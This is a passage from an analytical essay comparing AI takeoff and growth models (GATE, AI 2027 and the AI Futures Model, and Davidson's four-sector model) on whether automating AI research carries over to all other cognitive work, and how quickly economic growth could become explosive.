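The choice to measure research input in researchers or in dollars also affects whether the loop can accelerate on its own. The paper's returns to software research are 1.25 when measured in researchers, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration, but its exponents give only 0.44 when measured in dollars. The online documentation lists 1.25 as the default for this ratio, which conflicts with the paper.

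In GATE, even very productive AI researchers could not reach full automation through software alone, because the model caps the total improvement in software at a factor of 10,000. Even with the gains from longer thinking, full automation requires the largest training run to grow about 200 million times from its size at the start of 2025. More and better chips have to supply the remaining factor of 20,000, and the planner has to pay for them.

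In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) accept that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually describe it, is not possible in GATE. Software could improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the world economy also grew by something like 1,000 per cent. They report that some AI researchers consider the model far too conservative for this reason.

GATE can't be used as evidence that broad automation will come first, because its order of events follows from using a single automation curve and a research budget that depends on the economy. The model can't represent a case in which AI does all AI research but only 20 per cent of other work.

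GATE also assumes away the other two gaps. Epoch AI concedes in its launch post that AI without a body replaces people at every task in the model, when in practice it would need equipment such as robots. And a planner who wants the best for everyone runs the model's economy, so no regulator, customer or cautious manager keeps AI from doing a job it can do.

### The default results

With the default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23 per cent in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call the early growth "far too aggressive to be plausible". They put more weight on how little automation the acceleration requires. Growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI can do only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, requires AI to do between 50 and 70 per cent of tasks. Tighter bottlenecks between tasks usually don't prevent a large acceleration.

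The investment figures are just as extreme, with the planner spending $25 trillion on AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with the $500 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and conclude that the world may be investing too little. They also allow that investors may see something the model leaves out. An obvious candidate is uncertainty about whether more compute will automate every task, which all real investors have and the planner does not.

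Three optional add-ons make the model more cautious:

- The "R&D wedge" makes the planner underestimate what research achieves, as a company might if competitors copied its discoveries. With a wedge of 10, only a tenth of the research budget counts in the planner's calculations. Investment in 2025 barely changes, perhaps because the wedge doesn't reduce the return on buying chips.
- Investor uncertainty gives the planner doubts about how far automation can go. In the published run, the planner thinks there is an even chance that AI will never do more than 30 per cent of tasks. Together with the wedge, this cuts initial AI investment from 24 to about 15 per cent of world output.
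- Labour frictions stop people from changing tasks, so nobody moves from the work AI has taken over to the work it hasn't.

With all three switched on, growth is 12 per cent a year when AI can do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

In the uncertainty add-on, the planner can be unsure whether the last tasks can be automated, but not how much compute the next task will take. This is because the planner considers several possible curves that all follow the same path until one of them flattens out. The simulated economy always follows the most optimistic of these curves, so full automation happens if the planner gives it even a small chance.

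Yet the documentation lists the compute requirement among the settings that matter most, along with the size of the gap and the returns to chip and software research. Epoch AI based this judgment on experience of using the model and left a formal sensitivity analysis for later. The plausible range for T runs from 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, a factor of 100 million. If T stays at its default, the gap can range from about four to nine orders of magnitude. Each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 21 percentage points to the share of tasks AI can do when the gap is narrowest, but only 10 when it is widest. With the widest gap, however, the share begins to rise immediately, because the planner's stretched training run already exceeds C₀ at the start.

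Another reason to put little trust in the exact growth rates is that GATE has more than forty parameters and add-ons that can make the simulation especially unstable, as Epoch AI said about a year after the release. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model and admired it, was more worried about the fixed elasticity between tasks. An AI that first does routine work for experienced professionals makes them more valuable, but a later version might supervise or replace them. Golub suspected that many of the qualitative predictions would change if the elasticity could vary over time or between parts of the economy.

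### The case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who both worked on GATE, defended the order of events in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025). Those they disagreed with included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had all named faster science as a main benefit of AI.

Erdil and Barnett argue, in part, that automating ordinary jobs would create more economic value than automating research. US labour productivity grew by about 1.9 per cent a year between 1988 and 2022, and they attribute about 0.2 percentage points of this to private research and a similar amount to public research. Investment in capital accounts for around half the growth, and much of the rest comes from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Employers also spend about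 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

Erdil and Barnett accept that AI research might be an exception because of its feedback loop. They had earlier estimated about a 50% chance of runaway software progress, assuming that researchers' effort was the only input. But researchers also need chips to run experiments. In US manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. They calculate that if AI research had a similar elasticity, the runaway progress would stop before software became ten times as efficient. They admit that there is no good estimate of this elasticity for AI research.

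The part of the argument most relevant to the spillover assumption is that research takes more than abstract reasoning. Erdil and Barnett looked at 14 tasks that a US government survey lists for medical scientists and judged that only six could be done by abstract reasoning alone. Of the five most important, only one could. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples or directing long studies. They also had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and it classified much of the work as requiring physical presence or complex use of a computer. An AI that could do a researcher's whole job would have to work with other people, operate ordinary software and keep a project on course for months. They argue that by the time AI could do all this, it would already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

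If this is right, the spillover assumption is close to true but hardly matters. An AI that can do all of a researcher's work can also do most other office work, because both need the same abilities. But those abilities came from ordinary progress, mainly through larger training runs, rather than from automated researchers, so AI would have become able to do the office work anyway.

### Replies from those who expect research first

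The medical scientists are a poor guide to AI research because people do AI research on computers. The survey is therefore good evidence that AI will not automate all science early, but much weaker evidence about AI research, the one field that takeoff models depend on. AI researchers still need to manage long projects and work with others, but AI companies may be close to building systems that can do this. On the podcast of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Greenblatt estimated that once AI can handle tasks that take a person a week, it may be close to automating a research engineer's job, given some extra effort to fit it into the work. However, research engineers build and run experiments, and someone still has to choose which experiments are worth running.

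The figures on value don't settle the order of automation either. An AI company has reason to use its model for research if the results are worth the chips, even if other uses are more lucrative, and it can sell the same model to banks and hospitals at the same time. The historical share of growth due to research also comes from a period when the number of researchers rose slowly, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a thousandfold increase. Erdil and Barnett themselves expect that fully automating research, and nothing else, would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

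The strongest reply is that even if the abilities arrive together, research would be automated first because, as Davidson points out, AI companies face fewer obstacles when they use AI internally. A company can put a new model to work on its own research the day training ends, while a hospital first has to test it and reorganise its work, which few hospitals could do within a year or so. That delay might be long enough for the loop to produce something much more capable. Greenblatt and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel debated a version of this on the Dwarkesh Podcast. They discussed whether, within a year or so of human-level AI, the world could have tens of billions of superintelligences, each far better than human experts in every field.

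This reply holds only if the loop is fast and its results are general. Patel has long doubted both. He expects a shortage of computing power to slow the loop, and he thinks most recent progress in AI depends on data from human experts. If he is right about the data, a company could automate its own research early, using its own staff as the experts, and still need lawyers to teach its models law.

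## From superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence: AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from March 2027, when its AI can do all of its coding, to December 2027, when it reaches superintelligence. A supplement explains the timing of those nine months, and the group replaced it with a larger model in December 2025. Unlike Davidson's model and GATE, both the supplement and the larger model have a separate parameter for how much further an AI that has mastered AI research must improve before it masters all other cognitive work.

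### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, divide the period into three steps between four milestones:

- A superhuman coder (SC) does the job of the company's best coder 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 copies for every human researcher it has.
- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) does the same for the whole of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
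- A superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice as much as that person is ahead of the median researcher there.
- An artificial superintelligence (ASI) has a lead of that kind in every cognitive task, measured against the best and the median professional in each field.

The leads are on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth four times the median researcher's, a SIAR's work is worth 16 times the best researcher's.

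For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how many years human researchers would need to complete it without AI help or additional chips. They then estimate how much AI speeds up that research.

| Milestone | Speed-up of AI software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median calendar time to the next milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SC | 5 times | 4 years (15% chance of none) | 4 months |
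| SAR | 25 times | 19 years | 4 months |
| SIAR | 250 times | 95 years | 2 months |
| ASI | 2,000 times | | |

The speed-ups come mostly from small surveys and guesswork. For the SAR, the calculation starts with researchers who work 30 times faster but have only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. Informal polls suggest that this shortage would cut their pace to about 22 per cent, so research goes about 7 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply this by 3 for the extra copies and by 2.5 because every copy is as good as the best human, then roughly halve it because identical copies share blind spots, which gives a speed-up of 26. They rejected a more detailed breakdown that gave 417 because it felt too high.

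AI 2027 bases its speed-up estimate for the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) on a survey of eight of its authors' friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there. The median answer was 6.25 times, with research taste accounting for about 3.25. A SIAR is above a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) by twice the gap between a typical researcher and the best one. Since 3.25 squared is roughly 10, the speed-up rises from 25 to 250.

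### The arithmetic of the last step

The human-only times assume diminishing returns, with each equal gain in ability multiplying the total research ever done by the same factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland measure that total in years of work by human researchers. They put it at about 10 years when AI matches the company's median researcher and, in their central case, 15 years when it matches the best, an increase by a factor of 1.5. The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large a gain in ability, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 squared, or 2.25. The total therefore rises from 15 years to about 34, and the difference is the 19 years in the table.

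An ASI differs from a SIAR in two ways. It has to be further ahead in AI research, because it is compared with the whole field instead of one company. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this gap is a bit smaller than the one from SAR to SIAR. An ASI also has to be equally far ahead in all other cognitive work, for which they add half the SAR-to-SIAR gap. They expect an AI that is extremely good at AI research to need little further improvement for this, because "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains", especially if its training includes general skills.

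The two parts come to about 1.25 steps, which they raise to 1.5. (They explain the increase by saying that the returns to research, r, will rise. Higher returns would make the step shorter, so they presumably meant that r will fall.) The human-only time is then

34 × 2.25^1.5 − 34 ≈ 80 years

Running the calculation with a range of inputs gives a median of 95 years. Research speeds up from 250 to 2,000 times the human pace along the way, so those 95 years of work take 0.16 years, or about two months.

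Removing the half step for other work cuts the 80 years of human research to 42. The allowance for transfer is therefore 38 years, more than all the research it took to reach the SIAR. It adds only about three weeks to the forecast because AI does the research hundreds of times faster than people could. The following table keeps these speed-ups and changes only the number of steps.

| Steps from SIAR to ASI | Human-only time | Calendar time |
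|---|---|---|
| 1 (no allowance for other work) | 42 years | 4 weeks |
| 1.5 (Kokotajlo and Lifland's median) | 80 years | 7 weeks |
| 3 | 350 years | 7 months |
| 5 | 1,900 years | 3 years |
| 7.5 (the top of their 80% range) | 15,000 years | 25 years |

The time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Doubling the allowance for other work would barely change it, but an allowance of four steps would lengthen it from seven weeks to three years. The 80 per cent range for the human-only time runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end is probably too high. In a disclaimer added in December 2025, they say the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

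The speed-ups also apply only to AI software research. They cover the half step if a brilliant AI researcher needs only more software research to become a brilliant lawyer. If the AI also needs a year of practising lawyers' time, as Patel's doubts about data would suggest, that year is not sped up, and it is longer than the rest of the forecast for this step.

### How the earlier transfer from coding to research compares

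The step from superhuman coder (SC) to superhuman AI researcher (SAR) also involves transfer, from writing code to deciding which experiments are worth running. The supplement gives a 15 per cent chance that the first SC is already an SAR, because the skills carry over or differ only in background knowledge. It gives a 25 per cent chance that the AI needs new training environments, which would take people about two years to build. It gives a 30 per cent chance each to environments that need much more computation and obstacles that need new science, either of which would take about five years.

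Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is an 85 per cent chance that an AI better than any human coder would still lack some of the skills of the researchers it works for. They don't do a similar analysis for accountancy or medicine. They consulted professional forecasters from FutureSearch, who gave slower estimates than theirs for the first two steps, but the supplement includes no FutureSearch estimate for the last step.

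A similar analysis for other professions might not lengthen the forecast much. At 250 times human speed, five years of human research takes about a week. Even a profession that needed new science would therefore not delay full automation for long if the work were all software research, but whether it would be is the point in dispute.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* applies the bottleneck argument, known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law, to the parts of research that AI can't accelerate. Its author later conceded that the objection rested mainly on a misunderstanding of the milestones. A SAR has to be able to do every part of a researcher's job, including the part hardest to automate, so any bottleneck delays the milestone itself. The author reserved judgement on whether the human-only times were long enough to allow for such bottlenecks. The same question arises for the last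 step, because an ASI has to excel at every cognitive task. The half step must therefore be long enough for the task that is furthest behind, which may be much further behind than a typical one.

Kokotajlo and Lifland agree with Erdil and Barnett that AI research needs broad abilities that would carry over to other fields. They still expect it to be automated early, because companies have the incentive and the data to do so and because the work is cognitive. Both sides accept a version of the spillover assumption but disagree about the order of events. However, the more abilities AI research shares with other jobs, the less reason there is to expect it to be automated long before them, so a very short last step is in tension with a long lead for AI research.

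### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaces the separate guesses for each step with a single set of equations. It also includes growth in computing power, which the supplement left out.

The AI Futures Model begins with coding. The share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. At some point on the curve, AI becomes an automated coder (AC), which could replace a leading AI project's whole coding staff. To locate that point, the forecasters originally used METR's measurements of "time horizon", the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete, judged by how long they take people. The elasticity of substitution between coding tasks is only one third, so the tasks that AI can't yet do severely limit total coding output.

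Coding labour and chips together produce experiments. Each addition of coding labour helps less than the last, partly because the extra coders work in parallel and partly because they all wait for the same chips.

Research taste determines how much the project learns from each experiment. The model sets the median researcher's taste at 1 and a top researcher's at 3.7. The top researcher is one in a thousand, or about 3.1 standard deviations above the median. An AI's taste rises with its effective compute. As it surpasses more of the company's researchers, their average taste matters less, until the AI's taste alone determines how much the project learns from each experiment.

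The remaining equations are

research effort = research taste × experiments

rate of improvement in S = research effort × S^(1−β)

effective compute = training compute × S

The middle equation is Jones's, with research effort in place of the number of researchers. As before, S is the level of software and β reflects how ideas get harder to find. Higher effective compute then improves both coding and taste, which completes the feedback loop.

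After AC, better coding matters less because chips limit the number of experiments, so improvements in taste drive most of the acceleration. If each doubling of effective compute doubles taste m times, and m is greater than β, progress keeps getting faster even without additional chips or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

### The parameter that carries the step

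These equations cover coding and research taste, but not law, medicine or management. To estimate when broader abilities arrive, the model adds two milestones to its scale of research taste. These are TED-AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then ASI. The AI Futures Project calls the translation from AI research to general abilities "very rough".

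The AI Futures Model has a parameter for the number of median-to-top-human jumps above SAR needed to reach TED-AI, where one jump is the distance between the median researcher and the top one. A SIAR is two jumps above the top human, and the half step in the AI 2027 supplement is half that distance, so the supplement's allowance for all other cognitive work is equivalent to one jump.

Changing this number moves the date of the TED-AI milestone but not the curve of AI progress, because in the model TED-AI has no effect that a slightly weaker AI lacks. The parameter converts skill at choosing AI experiments into skill at everything else. Forecasters have no test for observing this conversion, since no AI has yet been one or two jumps above the best human researcher.

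Part of the gap is also built into the definition of TED-AI, which requires an AI that could fully automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States if it had three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Such a company could gather a lot of training data in that time. The definition covers only the ability to do remote work, not physical work or actual use.

### What one more jump costs

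With Lifland's median inputs from December 2025, a doubling of effective compute raises research taste by 0.248 doublings. That is about 1.35 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in effective compute. One jump therefore needs

3.1 / 1.35 ≈ 2.3 factors of ten

or roughly 200 times as much effective compute. Three jumps need a factor of about 7 million.

How long this takes depends mainly on whether there is a taste-only singularity. Lifland's median for β is 0.315, above 0.248, so there isn't one, and each doubling of taste takes 1.2 times as long as the one before. With the supplement's inputs, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before. Suppose the first jump above SAR takes a year in both cases and only taste improves.

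| Jump above SAR | Without a taste-only singularity (ratio 1.2) | With one (ratio 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 17 months | 6 months |
| Third | 24 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 35 months | 6 weeks |
| All four | 7.3 years | 1.9 years |

Assuming that other work is four jumps away rather than one adds less than a year to the forecast if there is a taste-only singularity, and more than six years if there is no singularity. With a taste-only singularity, no number of jumps would add much more than a year until AI approaches the limits of research taste.

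Growth in computing power limits the delay in the slower case. If training compute grew fourfold a year and software stopped improving, effective compute would still rise 200-fold in just under four years. A jump of that size can't take longer unless compute growth slows, which it may well do.

With Lifland's inputs, the median run of the full model takes about five years to get from AC to ASI. In the sensitivity analysis, which changes one input at a time, the rate at which AI's taste improves has the largest effect. Several other inputs can each stretch the time from AC to ASI beyond 6.5 years, including the number of jumps needed for TED-AI, how much better top researchers are than median ones, and how much research slows when there is less compute for experiments.

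### Results and adjustments

In 38 per cent of Lifland's runs there is a taste-only singularity, and in 17 per cent progress accelerates at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*. The new model is slower mostly because it uses a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The forecasters based this estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the range of human performance on other measures. That is a reasonable way to fill a gap in the data, but it assumes that research taste improves about as fast as other skills. The model therefore uses the spillover assumption twice, first to estimate the pace of research taste from other skills and again to estimate other skills from research taste.

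The forecasters adjust the results for what the model leaves out. Lifland raises the chance of reaching ASI within a year of AC from 26 to 30 per cent, and within three years from 43 to 60 per cent. His adjusted median is about two years, compared with the model's five. Kokotajlo's adjusted median is about a year and a half.

The main reason for these changes is that AI could also automate chip design, chip production and much of the wider economy. Lifland thinks this would often bring ASI within three years even without a taste-only singularity. But AI can't automate the wider economy until it can do other kinds of work. If that work is several jumps beyond SAR, this automation comes late in the slow runs, where the adjustment relies on it most. Chip design may be an exception because it is cognitive work somewhat similar to AI research, but chip production is not.

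The model in effect assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland separately pushes the date of AC back somewhat because it might not. Data is at least as likely to hold back the step from AC to ASI, because the work of other professions, unlike code, is often neither plentiful nor easy to check.

Kokotajlo considers the model the best available description of an intelligence explosion, but he trusts its takeoff predictions less than its predicted date for AC. In December 2025 he expected little new evidence on takeoff over the next year, and he thought disagreements about how to model takeoff mattered more than parameter values.

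### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Almost all the reasons were about coding: longer time horizons in METR's tests, the impressive performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the rapid growth of revenue from coding agents. Their medians for TED-AI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

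Nearly all of the change in the coding forecast carried over to the forecast for every other cognitive task. The later rerun of Davidson's model treated the change the same way. If AI has just become unusually good at coding, the number of jumps should have increased.

The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) adds two ways to estimate when AC will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In a simplified version of the uplift method, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift at AC at 20, so uplift minus one has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Kokotajlo got nearly the same answer from time horizon, revenue and uplift. Of the three, only revenue reflects anything beyond coding, since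 it depends partly on how useful AI is in other jobs.

The update also accounts for the time developers need to train a new model before they benefit from a software improvement. The earlier version assumed that improvements took effect immediately. This change makes the modeled takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

In the other direction, Lifland raised his estimates of how fast AI's taste improves and how much better top researchers are than median ones, after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. The third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, had higher estimates for both, and Kokotajlo had a higher estimate for how fast taste improves. The table shows what these inputs imply if everything else, including β, stays at Lifland's December medians.

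| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste (median = 1) | Length of each doubling of taste, relative to the last | Effective compute for one jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before the update | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 200-fold |
| Lifland, after the update | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 | 120-fold |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 | 60-fold |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.89 | 40-fold |

The forecasters' inputs are not far apart, but they fall on both sides of the threshold for a taste-only singularity. The number of jumps to TED-AI would matter a great deal with Lifland's inputs and much less with Kokotajlo's.

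Halstead accounts for hardware automation by capping the time from AC to TED-AI. In each run the cap is two years, five years or ten years, or there is no cap, with equal probability. So in a quarter of the runs, AI becomes as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks within two years of automating coding, however many jumps away that is. In those runs the cap, a guess about chips and factories, replaces the guess about how skills transfer. Halstead also sets a minimum of six months in a quarter of the runs, in case some research steps can't go faster.

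The forecasts in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are conditional on AI progress going as fast as is technically feasible, so they exclude government intervention to slow it down. According to the update, the world had been moving at about 70 to 90 per cent of the pace of *AI 2027*. This comparison covers the period before AC, so it can't test the scenario's predictions about transfer afterwards.

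### Whether research taste is one general skill

Modeling research taste lets the AI Futures Model go beyond the automation of AI research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) doesn't separate taste from software engineering. METR says its model therefore predicts when automated researchers will arrive but makes no predictions about takeoff. METR adds that takeoff could be faster than its model predicts if superhuman taste made AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

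There is some evidence on how good AI's taste is now, but it is mixed. Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could pick the AI safety research proposals that experienced researchers preferred. On 92 pairs of proposals, the models' scores ranged from 41 per cent, no better than chance, to 60 per cent, for Anthropic's Fable 5. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that experienced researchers would score 77 per cent. Halstead cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. P-Zero's tasks have answers that can be checked, while the safety proposals could be judged only against expert opinion. If that explains the difference, AI's taste is better where results are easy to verify, and progress in AI research may be a poor guide to progress in professions where they aren't.

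The model assumes that each jump multiplies research taste by the same factor, so an AI three jumps above the median researcher would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as that researcher's. A survey of 12 people gives some support for a constant factor within the human range, but there is no evidence for one above it. The model does slow the growth of taste as it nears an assumed limit.

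Taste may also be too specific to each field to be represented by a single number. Researchers develop it by watching experiments succeed and fail, and it goes out of date as their field moves on. On this account, an AI with superb judgement about training runs would still need to see the results of many drug trials before it could choose drug trials well, and no number of jumps in AI research would supply those results. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) argues more broadly that automating AI research is not sufficient for general superintelligence, and calls the opposite view "almost the default story of AI progress".

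Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest a reason transfer might be easier, though they use it to explain how a superhuman coder could turn out to be a superhuman researcher. A great scientist may differ from a great engineer mainly in knowledge, while both rely on the same habits of making plans and noticing when they are stuck. If the same is true of a great scientist and a great lawyer, an AI that had acquired those habits in AI research would mostly need to learn law. A year at a law firm might still teach it things it couldn't learn from books.

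## How much automation outside software the growth models need

Economic growth could accelerate sharply even if AI never mastered law or medicine, provided it did a small part of the work in every field and did that part in enormous quantities. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues calculate how large that part has to be. They call growth explosive if the growth rate keeps rising. Unlike GATE, which has a single automation curve for all work, their model has a separate automation share for each of four sectors, so it can represent an economy in which AI does all AI software research and very little else.

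### Four sectors and one supply of AI labour

One sector produces goods and services, and the other three do research. Software research improves AI algorithms, hardware research gets more computation out of each dollar spent on chips, and general research raises productivity in the rest of the economy. In each sector, people and AI divide the tasks according to the formula for effective labour given at the start. The automation shares are f_Y for production, f_S for software, f_H for hardware and f_A for general research.

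All four sectors draw on the same supply of AI labour:

AI labour = software × computation per dollar × dollars' worth of chips

To see when growth explodes, suppose AI labour rises by 1 per cent. Effective labour in software research then rises by f_S per cent, and software eventually improves by f_S × r_S per cent, where r_S is the returns to software research. Because software is one of the three factors in AI labour, AI labour rises by a further f_S × r_S per cent. Hardware research adds f_H × r_H per cent in the same way.

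Production works through investment. Effective labour there rises by f_Y per cent, and once investment has caught up, output and the stock of chips are f_Y per cent larger too. General research raises productivity by f_A × r_A per cent. Investment magnifies that gain by 1/(1−α), where 1−α is the share of income that goes to labour. Growth is explosive if the first 1 per cent of AI labour leads to more than another 1 per cent:

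f_Y + f_S·r_S + f_H·r_H + f_A·r_A/(1−α) > 1

Davidson and colleagues set the labour share at 0.6 and take the returns to research from published estimates.

| Sector | Returns to research | Weight in the condition | Contribution if AI does 5% of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | none | 1 | 0.05 |
| Software research | about 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Hardware research | 5 | 5 | 0.25 |
| General research | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.03 |

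Hardware research has the largest weight because each doubling of cumulative research effort has brought five doublings of computation per dollar. In general research, a doubling of effort has brought only about a third of a doubling in productivity.

The weights add up to about 7.5, so if AI does the same share of tasks in every sector, growth becomes explosive once that share passes 13 per cent. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues add that 8 per cent is enough to double the long-run growth rate. The effect rises steeply with automation because each round of feedback builds on the last. At 4 per cent automation, an extra 1 per cent of AI labour grows to about 1.4 per cent after all the rounds. At 8 per cent it grows to 2.5 per cent, and at 12 per cent to about 10 per cent.

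Even after automation crosses the threshold, the explosion can take years. In the simulations, output reaches a singularity, meaning it becomes infinite, after 16 years if AI does 15 per cent of tasks in every sector and after 9 years if it does 20 per cent. Davidson and colleagues treat the singularity as a sign of how fast growth could become, and they describe their result as "a statement about possibility".

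### When AI does all software research

If AI does all software research and nothing else, the sum is exactly 1. With a fixed stock of chips, software would improve at a constant percentage rate, because better software would exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If people kept adding chips at a steady rate, the growth rate of software would itself grow exponentially, which would be extremely fast but would not produce a singularity.

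If AI also does 5 per cent of the tasks in the other three sectors, the sum rises to about 1.33 and the simulation reaches a singularity within six years. If AI does only 80 per cent of software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere, the sum is 1.13 and the singularity takes about 16 years.

The sum doesn't determine the date by itself. With 20 per cent automation everywhere, the sum is 1.5, higher than in the six-year case, yet the singularity takes three years longer. This is probably because the loops start at different speeds. The computation needed to train an AI to a given level has fallen by about two thirds a year, so the software loop begins with efficiency tripling annually, far faster than any economy builds up capital.

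The next table keeps software research fully automated and varies both the automation of the other sectors and the returns to software research.

| AI's share of tasks in the other three sectors | r_S = 1 | r_S = 1.2 | r_S = 1.5 | r_S = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.50 | 1.80 |
| 1% | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.57 | 1.87 |
| 5% | 1.33 | 1.53 | 1.83 | 2.13 |
| 20% | 2.31 | 2.51 | 2.81 | 3.11 |

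At a return of 1, even 1 per cent automation elsewhere is enough to cross the threshold, mainly because software alone already comes close. Davidson and colleagues warn that an economy just over the threshold might take many decades to reach a singularity. At a return of 1.2 or above, software research can cross the threshold without any automation in other sectors. Below 1, automation elsewhere is essential, with about 3 per cent required at a return of 0.8 and almost 8 per cent at 0.5.

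The research equation Ord uses gives a rough idea of how long the loop would take on software alone. Suppose software efficiency is tripling every year when AI takes over, the number of chips stays fixed, and λ, the allowance for duplicated effort, is one half. The singularity then comes after 11 years if the return is 1.2, after 5.5 years if it is 1.5, and after 4 years if it is 1.8. Setting λ to 1 halves these times.

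Most of the effect of automating five per cent of tasks elsewhere comes from hardware research, which supplies 0.25 of the extra 0.33. Without it, the sum is only 1.08. For production to supply the same 0.25, AI would have to do a quarter of all the tasks in producing goods and services. So the six-year result depends on AI that is useful to chip designers, whose work has a lot in common with AI research. The model includes buying chips with the economy's output, but not the physical work of making them.

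### One software level and fixed automation shares

The model includes a limited spillover assumption. A single software level multiplies AI labour in all four sectors, so when automated researchers double the efficiency of AI, the number of AI chip designers and AI bookkeepers doubles along with the number of AI researchers. But Davidson and colleagues choose the automation shares themselves, so AI takes over new tasks only when they raise a share, however much the software improves.

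A millionfold increase in AI labour would only double effective labour in a sector where AI does 5 per cent of the tasks. People would still be doing the other 95 per cent when the simulation reached its singularity. Output can still become infinite because the formula for effective labour has an elasticity of substitution of 1, so unlimited AI work on a few tasks can make up for scarce human work on the rest. With an elasticity below 1, growth would trail off if the share of tasks done by AI stayed fixed.

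The result therefore gives little support to the claim that automating AI research leads to automating all tasks. It shows that growth might explode even without broad automation, which is a different reason to take the feedback loop seriously.

The shared software level matters a great deal to that conclusion. The exponent s, used earlier to loosen the same assumption in Davidson's takeoff model, can show how much. Let AI labour outside software research depend on software^s, so that gains carry over fully when s is 1 and not at all when s is 0. Write a for the software term in the condition and b for the other three terms together. The strength of the combined loops is then the larger solution x of

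x² − (a + b)x + ab(1 − s) = 0

and growth is explosive if x is above 1. When s is 1, x is simply a + b, as before.

| Case | s = 1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| 80% of software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.13 | just under 1 | 0.80 |

If software gains stayed within software research, 5 per cent automation elsewhere would not strengthen the software loop. The 16-year singularity would disappear if half of those gains carried over.

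A value of s near 1 is easier to defend here than in Davidson's takeoff model, where s had to cover training AI for entirely new tasks. Here it covers only tasks that AI can already do. If the same general model designs chips and keeps accounts, halving the computation needed to run it helps with both. The gains would carry over less well if companies reduced the computation their AI researchers need by turning them into small, specialised systems.

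*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds the link that the network model lacks, at least within research, by having the share of research tasks that only people can do shrink as AI improves. Research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates: the rate at which effective compute grows with better technology, and μ/(1−σ). Here μ is how quickly the human-only share shrinks, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

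Suppose each doubling of the technology level doubles effective compute but cuts the human-only share by only 20 per cent, and σ is one half. Research capacity then rises by 56 per cent with each doubling, because the tasks left to people hold back the rest. The loop explodes only if this slower rate overcomes diminishing returns. The paper's μ describes only research. Measuring how fast the human-only share of legal tasks shrinks as AI software improves would give a rate very close to the spillover parameter that takeoff models need.

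### Estimates of the returns to software research

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats a return of 1 as the line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down, as in the research equation given at the start. The network model's value is about 1, so a modest error in it changes whether progress from AI research alone speeds up or slows down.

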